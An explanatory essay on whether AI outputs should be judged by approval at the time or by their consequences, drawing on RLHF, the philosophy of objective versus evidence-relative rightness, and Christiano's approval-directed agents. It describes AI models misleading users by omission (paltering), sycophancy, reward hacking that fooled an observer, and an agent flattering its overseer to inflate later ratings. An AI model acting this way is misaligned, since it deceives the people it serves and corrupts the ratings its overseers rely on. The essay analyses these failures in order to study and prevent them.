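# Judging AI outputs by approval at the time or by their consequences

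## Two moments at which an AI output can be judged

People can judge an AI system's output when it appears or after seeing its consequences. An output here means anything the system produces that someone can accept, reject or act on, such as an answer, a recommendation, code or a payment. The principal is the person or organisation the system works for, and the judge is whoever rates the output. The same person is often both, as when a user asks a chatbot for advice and then presses its thumbs-up button. The judge may also be a hired rater, a court or a second AI model.

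A judge makes an approval-time judgment when the output appears, using what anyone can know at that point, and a consequence-based judgment later, from what followed from the output. The two differ when an approved output later does harm, or when a rejected one would have turned out well. People disagreed about which should count long before AI. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) opens with a complaint that the philosopher Antoine Arnauld made in 1662: when chance spoils a result, people blame someone who acted as wisely as the circumstances allowed. The choice matters in practice for AI because developers train models on ratings, and the models learn to produce whatever gets a good rating.

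### A supplier that fails

An assistant advises the owner of a small firm to switch to a new supplier. It estimates a 90% chance that the switch saves the firm $10,000 and a 10% chance that the supplier fails and costs the firm $30,000. The expected gain, or the average over many such bets, is 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $30,000 = $6,000. The owner hears all of this and approves, but the supplier later fails. Was the recommendation acceptable?

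The recommendation was good if judged by approval at the time, but not if judged by its consequences, since the firm is $30,000 poorer. Philosophers would say that it was right relative to the evidence and wrong relative to the facts. Decision analysts, who advise on choices under uncertainty, would call the failure bad luck. Baron and Hershey quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who saw a decision as a bet and held that any evaluation of it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". A hundred firms that took the same advice could expect to gain $600,000 in total, although about ten of them would lose money. On average, the advice is worth taking until the chance of failure reaches 25%.

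In a second version of this case, the assistant has the same forecast but tells the owner only that the new supplier will most likely save the firm $10,000. The owner approves and the supplier fails, as before. The assistant has misled the owner with a literally true statement, which *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls paltering. In the paper's similar example, an assistant praises a fund's strong historical returns and leaves out its high risks.

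The bet still has an expected gain of $6,000, but the approval has lost its value. Expected gain counts a dollar lost the same as a dollar won, which doesn't suit a firm with $25,000 in the bank, because one failure would bankrupt it. The owner knows how much the firm has, and the assistant may not. So if the owner approves after hearing about the 10% chance of failure, that is some evidence that the firm can bear the loss. An owner who wasn't told might have refused if they had known, or kept the old supplier for half the orders, so their approval shows little more than that they want the $10,000. Consequences don't reliably expose the omission either, because the supplier delivers nine times in ten, and then nobody has a reason to ask what the assistant left out.

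The owner could also have turned the recommendation down, which gives four cases in all.

| Case | What happens to the firm | Acceptable by approval at the time? | Acceptable by consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and good | It saves $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Approved and harmful | It loses $30,000 | Yes | No |
| Rejected and would have been good | It misses a saving of $10,000 | No | Yes |
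| Rejected and would have been harmful | It escapes a loss of $30,000 | No | No |

The two standards disagree about approved outputs that do harm and rejected outputs that would have done good. Only the first kind is easy to find. The ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) warns managers that there is usually no way to see what a rejected alternative would have led to. An owner who refuses the new supplier keeps the old one and usually can't tell whether he missed a saving or avoided a loss, though occasionally a competitor signs with the supplier and he finds out. At these odds, nine in ten refusals are mistakes when judged by their consequences, but hardly any are discovered. A list of known failures will therefore make approval look like too lenient a standard, because it includes almost no good advice that people turned down.

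### Three questions that often run together

The distinction between judging an AI output at the time and judging it by its consequences combines three questions: when the judge gives the verdict, what information the judge uses, and whether the verdict is about the choice of output or its result.

The time at which someone judges an output does not determine what information they use. An auditor reviewing the supplier recommendation a year later can choose to consider only whether it made sense given the forecast at the time. Conversely, in *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show raters a simulated outcome of a piece of advice before asking for a rating, which gives the raters a kind of hindsight before anything has happened in the real world.

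Baron and Hershey distinguish three kinds of information. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew when deciding, judge information is what only the judge knows when judging, and joint information is what both know. Here the assistant is the actor. If it tells the owner everything, the 10% is joint information, and the later failure is judge information that the assistant could not have used. If it leaves out the 10%, that figure becomes actor information. An owner who relies on what the assistant said will then accept the recommendation, while an inspector who can read the assistant's forecast will object to it the same day. Both are judging at the time of the output, so a standard based on what could be known then must also specify who could know it.

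Thinking longer and waiting longer also help a judge in different ways, and *Future-as-Label* (2026) makes this distinction for training. A language model that rates another model's prediction usually works from the same information the predictor had, and can pass on its own biases. *Future-as-Label* instead bases the reward on how the event turned out. Training uses events that are already over. The predicting model sees only information from before a cut-off date, while the judge also sees what happened afterwards.

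The owner can say "that was sensible advice" and "that went badly" without contradiction. Still, a result may be fair evidence about a choice. Suppose the owner is 80% sure that the assistant's figure of 10% is sound, and thinks that if it isn't, the true chance of failure was about 50%. After the supplier fails, the owner should be only 44% sure of the figure, since 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10) ≈ 0.44. Had the owner been certain of the 10%, the failure would not have changed the owner's view of it. Baron and Hershey accept this indirect use of results. They add that it matters most when the judge has little other information, and especially when decision makers have a motive to deceive about what they knew. That describes the assistant that leaves out the 10% fairly well. Outcome bias, as they use the term, is the mistake of letting the result change the verdict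 when the judge already has all the relevant information.

These questions help to place the forms of judgment that mix the two standards:

- **Approval after long reflection.** The judge works from the evidence of the day, with hours to think about it, and the verdict is about the choice. Proposals for approval-directed agents, which would take whatever action their overseer would rate highest, rely on this form. Reflection would catch a slip in the arithmetic. It would catch the missing 10% only if the owner thought to ask.
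- **Approval after the judge knows the result.** This is hindsight feedback. The verdict is late and so is the information, but its subject is often unclear. An owner who answers "dissatisfied" after the failure may be rating the advice, the supplier or the loss.
- **Approval by a judge who forecasts results.** This is foresight feedback, and it is early on both counts, though its subject is the result.

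Foresight feedback is more common than the term suggests. Liang and colleagues argue in *RLHS* that the helpfulness of advice often depends on what happens once the user acts on it, and so isn't a property of the text itself. If so, much ordinary approval includes a forecast. The owner who approves the supplier is predicting that the switch will benefit the business, based partly on what the assistant said.

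### How a rating becomes a target

A person who rates a single recommendation affects one decision, but when a developer trains a model on many ratings, the raters' idea of an acceptable answer shapes every later answer the model gives. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in three steps.

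After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so developers then train it on example questions with good answers. Next, people compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns any answer a single number, the reward. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

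The usual way of turning comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A one-point lead in reward means A wins 73% of comparisons, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predicted percentages fit the raters' choices. What happened to people who followed the advice can affect the rewards only if the raters knew about it when they chose.

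So the reward is a proxy for the judges' approval, which is itself a proxy for whatever makes an answer worth having. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can over-optimize it. The resulting failure is called reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training while doing something its designers did not want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recalls an early case in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the human observer.

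The supplier example works the same way. Suppose raters compare a recommendation that mentions the 10% with one that doesn't, and can't see the forecast behind either. If 60% of them prefer the version without the worrying number, the reward model will score it about 0.4 higher. Training will then favour leaving out such risks, for other firms and suppliers as well, even if nobody intends it.

*Machine Bullshit* provides some experimental support for the worry. Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop in which the assistant could see product features hidden from the shopper. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, and paltering (misleading with true statements) rose by 57.8%. The models were small, and a larger language model replaced human raters during training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants.

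A commercial case followed a similar course. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when it sets rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. But the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear, to the point of fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company believes the new signal was only one of several changes that together caused the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term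 satisfaction heavy weight, a move from the earlier moment of judgment towards the later one.

RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a model. Lambert also lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. This method seems to judge outputs by their consequences, but only over a very short horizon (the period over which the judge counts consequences), because a test result arrives almost at once. Rogero points out that passing tests is itself a proxy for working code.

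### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can inform the choice between the standards. Philosophical and formal argument can establish what each standard commits a judge to and when a model could score better by influencing the judge instead of doing the task better, but not how often that happens. Experiments on human judges can isolate the effect of knowing a result by presenting the same decision with different outcomes. Training experiments compare models that learned from different ratings, often in simulated settings like the shop, where the true value of each purchase is easy to compute.

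Studies of people using AI are closer to ordinary life. They can compare what users approve of at the time with what the same users report later, but they have less control over what happens in between. Case reports contain real harm and real reversals, but they over-represent outputs that someone accepted, because refused outputs leave no record. Liability law provides a different kind of evidence, a record of how courts have settled the question for people and products. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, while strict liability can make someone pay for the damage however careful they were.

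## Right on the facts or right on the evidence

Philosophers call an option right relative to the evidence if it is the best choice given the evidence available when someone chooses. It is right relative to the facts if it is the best choice given all the facts, known or not. When the supplier failed, these were different options. In some cases the sensible choice doesn't even aim at the best result, so such a difference isn't always due to bad luck in pursuing that result.

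### Choosing an option known not to be best

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard case in 1991, and *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter, 2011) quotes it in full. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

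Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 80 and John's death −10,000. If drug A is sure to bring partial relief, its expected value is 80. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −4,950. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that it is not the best drug on the facts.

Derek Parfit used a case with the same structure, which *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) traces back to Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the shaft with the miners in it, all ten live. If they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water half-fills both shafts and only the lowest miner drowns.

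| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Blocking a shaft saves 10*p* miners on average, where *p* is the chance that they are in it, so the rescuers should leave both shafts open unless they are more than 90% sure where the miners are. They would leave both open knowing that blocking the right shaft would save everyone.

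G. E. Moore, who thought that rightness depends on the facts, held that under ordinary uncertainty we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably the best thing to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this can't justify the rescuers in saying they ought to block neither shaft, since they are certain that another option is better. They also doubt Moore's reply in cases where one option is probably best. A driver who speeds through a blind crossing on a country road will very probably meet nobody, but still shouldn't do it. If the hazard were a mud puddle, the odds and the ranking of the outcomes could be the same, but the right choice might be different, because the worst outcome would be less bad and a ranking doesn't show how bad each outcome is.

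The same point applies to rating AI outputs after the event. Suppose one AI system advises rescuers at a hundred such mines and always tells them to block neither shaft, while another guesses a shaft each time. The cautious system saves 900 of the 1,000 miners and the guesser about 500. A judge who scores each output by lives saved will prefer the cautious system. But if the judge instead asks whether each output was the best available, now that everyone knows where the miners were, the cautious system will score 0 out of 100 and the guesser about 50. Both methods look at consequences, but a model trained on the second set of scores would learn to guess, even though guessing saves fewer people.

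### Objectivists and their critics

Objectivists hold that only the facts determine whether an act is right. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, gives a qualified defence of this view. In one of his cases, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for a wallet. All Chen's evidence suggests flipping it is harmless, but the switch will set off a bomb that kills twenty people. An objectivist says Chen would do wrong by flipping it but would be blameless. Graham compares this with walking out of a cloakroom in somebody else's identical jacket, which violates the owner's right although nobody should be indignant about it. Chen would even deserve blame for refusing to flip the switch, since as far as Chen knows, there is no reason not to help.

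Critics complain that objectivism is useless to people who lack the facts. Graham answers that such people can put the objective theory's verdicts on each possible outcome into a reasonable decision theory. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life go well can use that belief when choosing under uncertainty, even though the facts settle how much pleasure each choice will bring. In the miners case, someone deciding what to do would use the moral theory to value saving ten people, nine or none, and the decision theory to average those values.

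This seems a fair answer to the charge of uselessness, but the method recommends drug A, which the objectivist must still call the wrong drug. Kiesewetter argues that rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, so a doctor who believed objectivism would have to rule out A and risk John's life. The objectivist has to reply that a conscientious doctor sometimes knowingly does wrong to avoid the risk of something much worse.

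Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends the main alternative, the Prospective View, on which obligation depends on the available evidence. In his first rough version, people should choose what is probably the best option, but that would rule out drug A, which has no chance of being the best. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a better version, on which people should choose whatever is most reasonable from the moral point of view. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, explains why rightness might depend on what is reasonable. Goodness belongs to states of affairs, such as John's recovery, while rightness belongs to choices, and how much risk a choice may impose is partly a moral question.

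Mason doesn't think that this view always guides people better than objectivism does. Smith (2011) challenged Zimmerman on this point in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, and Mason adapts the challenge to Jill's case. With one treatment, the patient will probably lose a foot. Of two others, one cures and one kills, and a more capable doctor could work out which is which from Jill's evidence. If a colleague tells Jill only that the first treatment isn't the most reasonable choice, she learns nothing she can safely use. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman revised his view significantly in response. Like Jill, people who rate AI outputs can have all the evidence in front of them and be unable to work out what it supports.

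Parfit offered a way to avoid choosing sides by distinguishing several senses of "wrong". *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes the passage where he defines them. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. Matching senses cover what people believe and what their evidence supports. Chen's act would then be wrong only in the fact-relative sense, so the two sides would have nothing left to dispute.

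Zimmerman thinks Parfit's distinctions fail the person who has to act. In his variant of the drug case, drug A is in fact best for John, Jill believes B is best, and her evidence favours C. An adviser could tell her that she objectively ought to give A, subjectively ought to give B and prospectively ought to give C. Jill would reasonably reply that she wants to know which drug to give. The distinctions therefore suit a judge more than a decision maker. A hospital reviewing an AI's advice can record one verdict on the evidence and another on the facts, but the AI had to recommend one drug.

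Kolodny and MacFarlane find a faulty inference in the miners case that people also make in hindsight. It seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B. This contradicts the obvious answer that they should block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" and P, isn't valid for sentences like these. What people ought to do depends on their information, and supposing that the miners are in A changes that information.

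Giving up modus ponens is drastic. Willer's *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* argues that the puzzle can be solved without doing so, and philosophers are still proposing solutions, including Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026). But a reviewer doesn't need to settle the logic to be suspicious of the familiar complaint "The miners were in A, so the AI should have told us to block A," because it makes the disputed inference after the event.

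### When the adviser knows more

The way people give advice seems to support the objectivists. An adviser who knows that drug C is the cure will tell Jill that she ought to give C, and Jill will probably agree that she was wrong to settle on A. If "ought" referred only to the evidence Jill had when she asked, the adviser's statement would be false. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote Judith Thomson, who said that when people ask for her moral advice, she sees her job as finding out what is true and not just what they believe. An AI system is often in the adviser's position because it can draw on more of the medical literature than the doctor who consults it.

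A second version of the miners case weakens this argument. Here the adviser doesn't know where the miners are either, but does know how the water will flow. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal off A, so all the water will go into B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide between the shafts, drowning one miner. Blocking A therefore saves nine for certain, while blocking B or blocking neither saves five on average. The adviser should say "block A", even though that isn't best on the rescuers' evidence and the adviser knows it isn't best on the facts. Good advisers speak from the best evidence they have. The case counts against judging advice by the listener's prior evidence alone, but it doesn't establish objectivism.

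Kiesewetter's solution is to look at the evidence Jill has when she acts instead of when she asks. By then the adviser has told her about C, so it is true that she ought to give it. The solution has some surprising results:

- If the adviser is out of earshot, Jill ought to give A.
- If she hears the adviser and distrusts them for no good reason, she ought to give C, because the evidence is available to her and she is ignoring it.
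- If she has good reason to distrust them, she ought to give A, even though the adviser is right.

This third result matters most for AI. A chatbot with a record of confident mistakes may have good grounds for telling Jill to give C, but she would still be right to refuse. If it shows her a trial report she can check, she ought to give C. Mason makes a related point about ordinary speech. If a knowledgeable colleague told Jill to prescribe B, she would take it as a claim about the evidence and ask what the evidence was.

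Advice can also be correct but dangerously incomplete. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) considers an all-knowing adviser who could tell the rescuers to block a shaft without telling them which. Blocking a shaft is part of the best plan, but if the rescuers would then pick the wrong one, no well-meaning adviser would tell them only that. An AI that can give only part of the best plan may do better to recommend blocking neither shaft.

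### Whose evidence counts

The owner of the small firm can now keep the old supplier or switch to one of two new ones, North and South. As before, switching saves $10,000 unless the new supplier fails, in which case the firm loses $30,000. The owner knows only that about three in ten new suppliers fail. The assistant has analysed payment records and puts the chance of failure at 10% for North and 20% for South. Neither the owner nor the assistant has seen a court filing that shows North's bank is suing it. Anyone who knew about the filing would put North's chance of failure at 50%.

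| Evidence used | Expected gain from North | Expected gain from South | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | Keep the old supplier |
| The assistant's | $6,000 | $2,000 | North |
| What either could have found | −$10,000 | $2,000 | South |

The assistant recommends North and gives no reasons. North was the best choice given the assistant's evidence, staying where it was would have been best for the firm given the owner's evidence, and South was best given the evidence either of them could have found. Any of the three could turn out to be right on the facts. If North survives the lawsuit and South goes bankrupt, the assistant's advice will look excellent.

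Part of the conflict goes away once we separate the assistant's choice of what to recommend from the owner's choice of whether to accept it. In theories like Kiesewetter's, whether an act is right depends on the evidence of whoever is acting, so an owner with no grounds for trusting the assistant can be right to refuse advice that the assistant was right to give. But an assistant that knows how little evidence the owner has should also share the payment records. The owner would then have the same evidence as the assistant, and the first two rows of the table would match.

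The court filing is harder, because someone could have found almost anything. Kiesewetter imagines that Jill spends the evening before her decision searching the library, where her evidence suggests she should look, and finds nothing. A former colleague has just discovered which drug is the cure. Jill could have learned this with one phone call, but she had no reason to make it. Kiesewetter thinks the colleague's discovery shouldn't count, because what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she would have if she searched as she should.

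We can estimate how much the assistant should spend looking for the filing. Suppose 5% of suppliers like North have one. Finding it would lead the firm to choose South, which improves its expected result by $12,000, so the search is worth 5% of that, or $600. If the assistant could have searched court records for a few cents, it should have done so, and its recommendation was poor even if North survives. If the search would have required an investigator and $2,000, the recommendation was reasonable. Courts apply a similar test in negligence cases when they consider what a reasonable person would have done.

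What counts as evidence is also less clear for an AI than for a doctor. It could be the text of the conversation, anything the model retains from training, or whatever its tools can fetch. Kiesewetter counts as evidence the facts a person would take into account if they used their rational capacities properly. For a language model, that would include a warning about North that it learned in training but failed to mention. This standard seems right in principle, but a judge who sees only the recommendation would have trouble applying it.

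### What makes an output right and how to choose one

In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales distinguished a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a procedure for deciding what to do. Utilitarians can therefore hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences without telling people to calculate consequences constantly. Peter Railton developed the idea in 1984 with his "sophisticated consequentialist", who often acts out of affection or habit but would change those habits if they made things worse overall. Graham notes that Fred Feldman and Holly Smith now favour "two-level" theories, a common answer to the complaint that objectivism can't guide anybody.

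So approval and consequences can be used together. A hospital could hold that treatment advice is right only if it is best for the patient, and still require a doctor to approve each of its AI's recommendations, because patients do better that way than when the AI acts on its own forecasts. The hospital would be using consequences as its criterion for right advice and approval as its procedure for deciding which advice to follow. It would judge the approval rule by how hundreds of patients fared, so it wouldn't drop the rule just because one approved treatment went badly.

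The distinction makes this arrangement coherent, but it gives no reason to think that approval leads to good results. The simulated shop assistants that earned top ratings while misleading their customers were also following an approval procedure. People have to try a particular procedure to find out whether it serves its criterion.

### Luck in results

Even people who accept all this tend to feel that a harmful result makes a choice worse. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem moral luck in two 1976 papers. Nagel compared two equally careless drivers, one of whom kills a child who runs into the road, while the other meets nobody. We blame the first driver more, although the only difference between them was outside their control. Williams described a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Williams thought only success could justify the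 painter's choice, and he can't know beforehand whether he will succeed.

One reply is that we blame the driver who killed someone because the death is evidence of how badly he was driving. That is often reasonable, and the owner who became less sure of the assistant's 10% after the supplier failed reasoned the same way. But it can't explain why we would judge two identical outputs differently. Suppose the same model gives two firms the same advice about similar suppliers, on the same evidence, and only one supplier fails. The failure is a reason to trust the model's forecasts less, but it counts equally against the advice to both firms.

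Another reply is to separate how much someone is to blame from what they are to blame for. The two drivers were equally reckless, but only one is to blame for a child's death. This fits the two firms better. If the advice was careless, the developer may owe compensation only to the firm that lost money, even though the advice to both was equally bad. Williams would probably say that this leaves something out. He observed that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels a kind of regret that a bystander doesn't, and that we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. But a person can feel that regret, and try to make amends, without having chosen badly.

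We can show by argument that blocking neither shaft was the right advice even though a miner drowned, and that a rule which rewards only the best option in hindsight will encourage guessing. But we have to check outcomes to learn how often the events an AI gives a 10% chance actually happen.

Judging by the facts also assumes there is a fact about what each rejected option would have led to. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks this assumption is highly dubious and a worse problem for consequentialists than our ignorance of the future. The difficulty is easy to miss in the miners case, because we are told where the water would have gone. Nobody can say as exactly how the firm would have fared over the next ten years with South.

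## The proposal for agents that do what their overseer would approve

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building an overseer's approval into how an AI makes decisions. An approval-directed agent predicts how its overseer would rate each action it could take, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. It has no goal such as healthy patients or higher profits. By contrast, if a hospital only requires a doctor to approve an AI's recommendations, the AI still chooses them by its own standard of what is best for the patient.

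### How the agent chooses

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, copied on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, calls the overseer Hugh. The agent estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself, so he can oversee many agents at once. If the agent could consult a system that answers questions in ordinary language, it would ask what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

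This is quite different from training a model on thumbs-up clicks. The owner who wasn't told about the 10% chance of failure approved the switch, but would have given the recommendation a low rating after learning what it left out. An approval-directed agent that predicted such ratings well would mention the risk, even if hiding it won more clicks.

The agent is supposed to predict what Hugh would prefer after hours of thought, rather than his quick preference. The forum comment *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates the difference with the game-playing program AlphaZero, which has a network that suggests a move immediately and a search that examines many continuations before settling on one. The network's suggestion corresponds to a person's quick preference about what to do next, and the search's result corresponds to that preference after reflection. Christiano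 doesn't want Hugh to reflect for too long, though, because a very long period of thought might change his priorities or convince him that he is living in a simulation.

Hugh should give a higher rating to the action he expects to have better consequences. His ratings are therefore foresight feedback, and consequences still affect them, but only through his predictions.

### What the design is meant to gain

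An AI with the wrong goal might never correct it, because giving up a goal rarely helps achieve it. Christiano also worries about less obvious commitments, such as a bad theory of decision-making or a bad attitude towards infinite quantities. An approval-directed agent commits its designers to very little. When something unforeseen happens, it does what Hugh would approve of in that situation. It repairs a flaw in its own design if Hugh would approve of the repair, and it shuts down if Hugh would rate shutting down highly, even if it could serve him better by staying on.

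The agent should also fail less dangerously. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions after only a superficial look, Christiano expects the agent to act half-heartedly and Hugh to notice soon, unless he has approved of actions that hide the problem. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano compares good behaviour to a point inside a massive crater. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will at least ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and can improve from there.

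Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, in the comments on Arbital. An agent might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get the notion of utility slightly wrong, and kill its users because that maximises its version of utility. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction, since almost any model of people would include the fact that they don't approve of being killed. Ryan Carey, commenting on the same page, accepts this for actions like those people normally take, but not for an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action. Carey's point seems right, particularly for agents that search methodically. If Hugh would wrongly give a perfect rating to one action in a million, an agent that considers a hundred actions will almost never find one, while an agent that considers ten million will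 find about ten.

Apathetic overseers may also do more harm than Christiano expected. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how a tired overseer may approve any plan with a fluent rationale. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents learn to supply fluent rationales, which makes careful checking even less likely. The paper argues that this feedback loop is possible but doesn't measure it. The argument doesn't undermine Christiano's contrast with hostile agents, but it makes it doubtful that Hugh would notice the problem soon, since even a badly explained supplier switch works out nine times in ten.

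The remaining advantage is that the overseer needs to know less. Judging whether a whole future is good might require Hugh to become far wiser than anyone alive, but Christiano argues in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a restatement from 2015, that Hugh can judge an action by knowing only what the agent knows. Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the agent's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A, Hugh can look at the same evidence, think for at least as long, and approve of A without finding out where the diamond is. The proposal uses evidence-relative rightness to make the overseer's job easier.

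Developers can then start with a simple agent and an ordinary person, and improve both together. The agent can advise Hugh while he rates, or help to oversee its more capable successor. Christiano thinks this should lead to a good outcome as long as each overseer can recognise a real improvement in the next. That is a large condition, but he thinks meeting it is easier than specifying a perfect overseer at the outset.

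### The weaker of the two sets the limit

Christiano concedes that the agent can do no better than the weaker of itself and Hugh, because it takes an action only if the action looks good to both. In his chess example, an agent playing to win should make good moves whatever Hugh thinks of them, while an approval-directed agent makes the moves Hugh would think good. It won't play a winning sacrifice that Hugh would call a blunder even after hours of study. It also wouldn't have played AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake, unless its overseer could judge the move better than they did.

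Christiano's remedy is to imagine Hugh with powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of time or even "the benefit of hindsight". Hugh might also judge smaller decisions than the sacrifice, such as whether the program should spend more time searching replies to a check. If each of a billion such choices gets hours of imaginary thought, the program as a whole can play far better than Hugh.

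This works for chess because people understand what makes a search thorough, and can test the search by playing games. The equivalent for running a company is less clear. In his essay on act-based agents (his later name for a family that includes approval-directed ones), Christiano admits that they "only have as much foresight as the user". He hopes that users can come close to keeping up by taking days to evaluate what an AI decides in seconds. If nobody can understand an action's benefit even then, the agent won't take it, however good it would have been.

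### The bridge

An overseer who knows more than the agent can also cause trouble if he rates actions the wrong way. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0.

Suppose the alternative is a detour, and the better action gets a rating of 1 and the other gets 0. Crossing is better if the bridge will hold, and the detour is better if it will collapse. With a 1% chance of collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. It would do so at any chance of collapse below 50%. A judge would make the same mistake by scoring advice to the mine rescuers on whether it named the right shaft, except that the judge does so after the event and the agent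 acts beforehand on the score it expects.

Christiano suggests two fixes and thinks Hugh should probably use both. First, Hugh can judge actions by what the agent knew, so that crossing gets a high rating only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. This requires Hugh to find out what the agent knew. Second, Hugh can make the ratings reflect the stakes, giving a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for needless caution.

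In a numerical example of the second repair, the detour costs $100 in time and fuel, and a collapse does $1 million of damage. A safe crossing gets a rating of 1 and a collapse gets 0. The detour loses a ten-thousandth as much as a collapse, so it gets 0.9999.

| How Hugh rates | Action | Rating if the bridge holds | Rating if it collapses | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
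| Best action only | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By the stakes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By the stakes | Detour | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

The agent now takes the detour, and would cross only if the chance of collapse were below 1 in 10,000. Hugh can rate this way without knowing anything about the agent's forecast, but he needs a very fine scale. If he rounded the detour's rating down even to 0.95, the agent would cross again. On a five-star scale, he would have to give the detour 4.9996 stars, which no real rater does.

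### Ratings that arrive afterwards

In the version of the proposal that learns from examples, Hugh can rate any past action at any time. He might rate Monday's work on Friday, once he has seen how it turned out. A clever agent will therefore predict Monday's rating by predicting what Hugh will enter on Friday, and it might spend the week influencing him to give a higher rating.

Christiano's answer depends on what the agent maximises. Suppose it can either do the accounts, which Hugh would rate 0.8, or send him a flattering email, which he would rate 0.4. The email would also put Hugh in a good mood, raising his ratings of the next ten actions from 0.8 to 0.9. An agent that maximises its total rating expects 0.8 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.8 from the accounts and 0.4 + 10 × 0.9 = 9.4 from the email, so it sends the email. The approval-directed agent compares only 0.8 with 0.4, so it does the accounts.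 It chooses by predicted rating, but doesn't count an action's effect on later ratings.

Christiano notes in passing that the forecast depends on what the agent expects itself to do, because its actions affect Hugh's later behaviour. Suppose flattery makes Hugh fond of flattery. If the agent expects to do the accounts, it predicts that an unflattered Hugh would rate the email 0.4 on Friday. If it expects to send the email, it predicts that a flattered Hugh would rate it 0.9, which favours sending it. Either way the agent does what it expected to do, and the rule doesn't seem to exclude the bad case, where it expects to send the email. Christiano also worries that someone else might enter fraudulent ratings, which could influence the agent as soon as it expected them. He called this version promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

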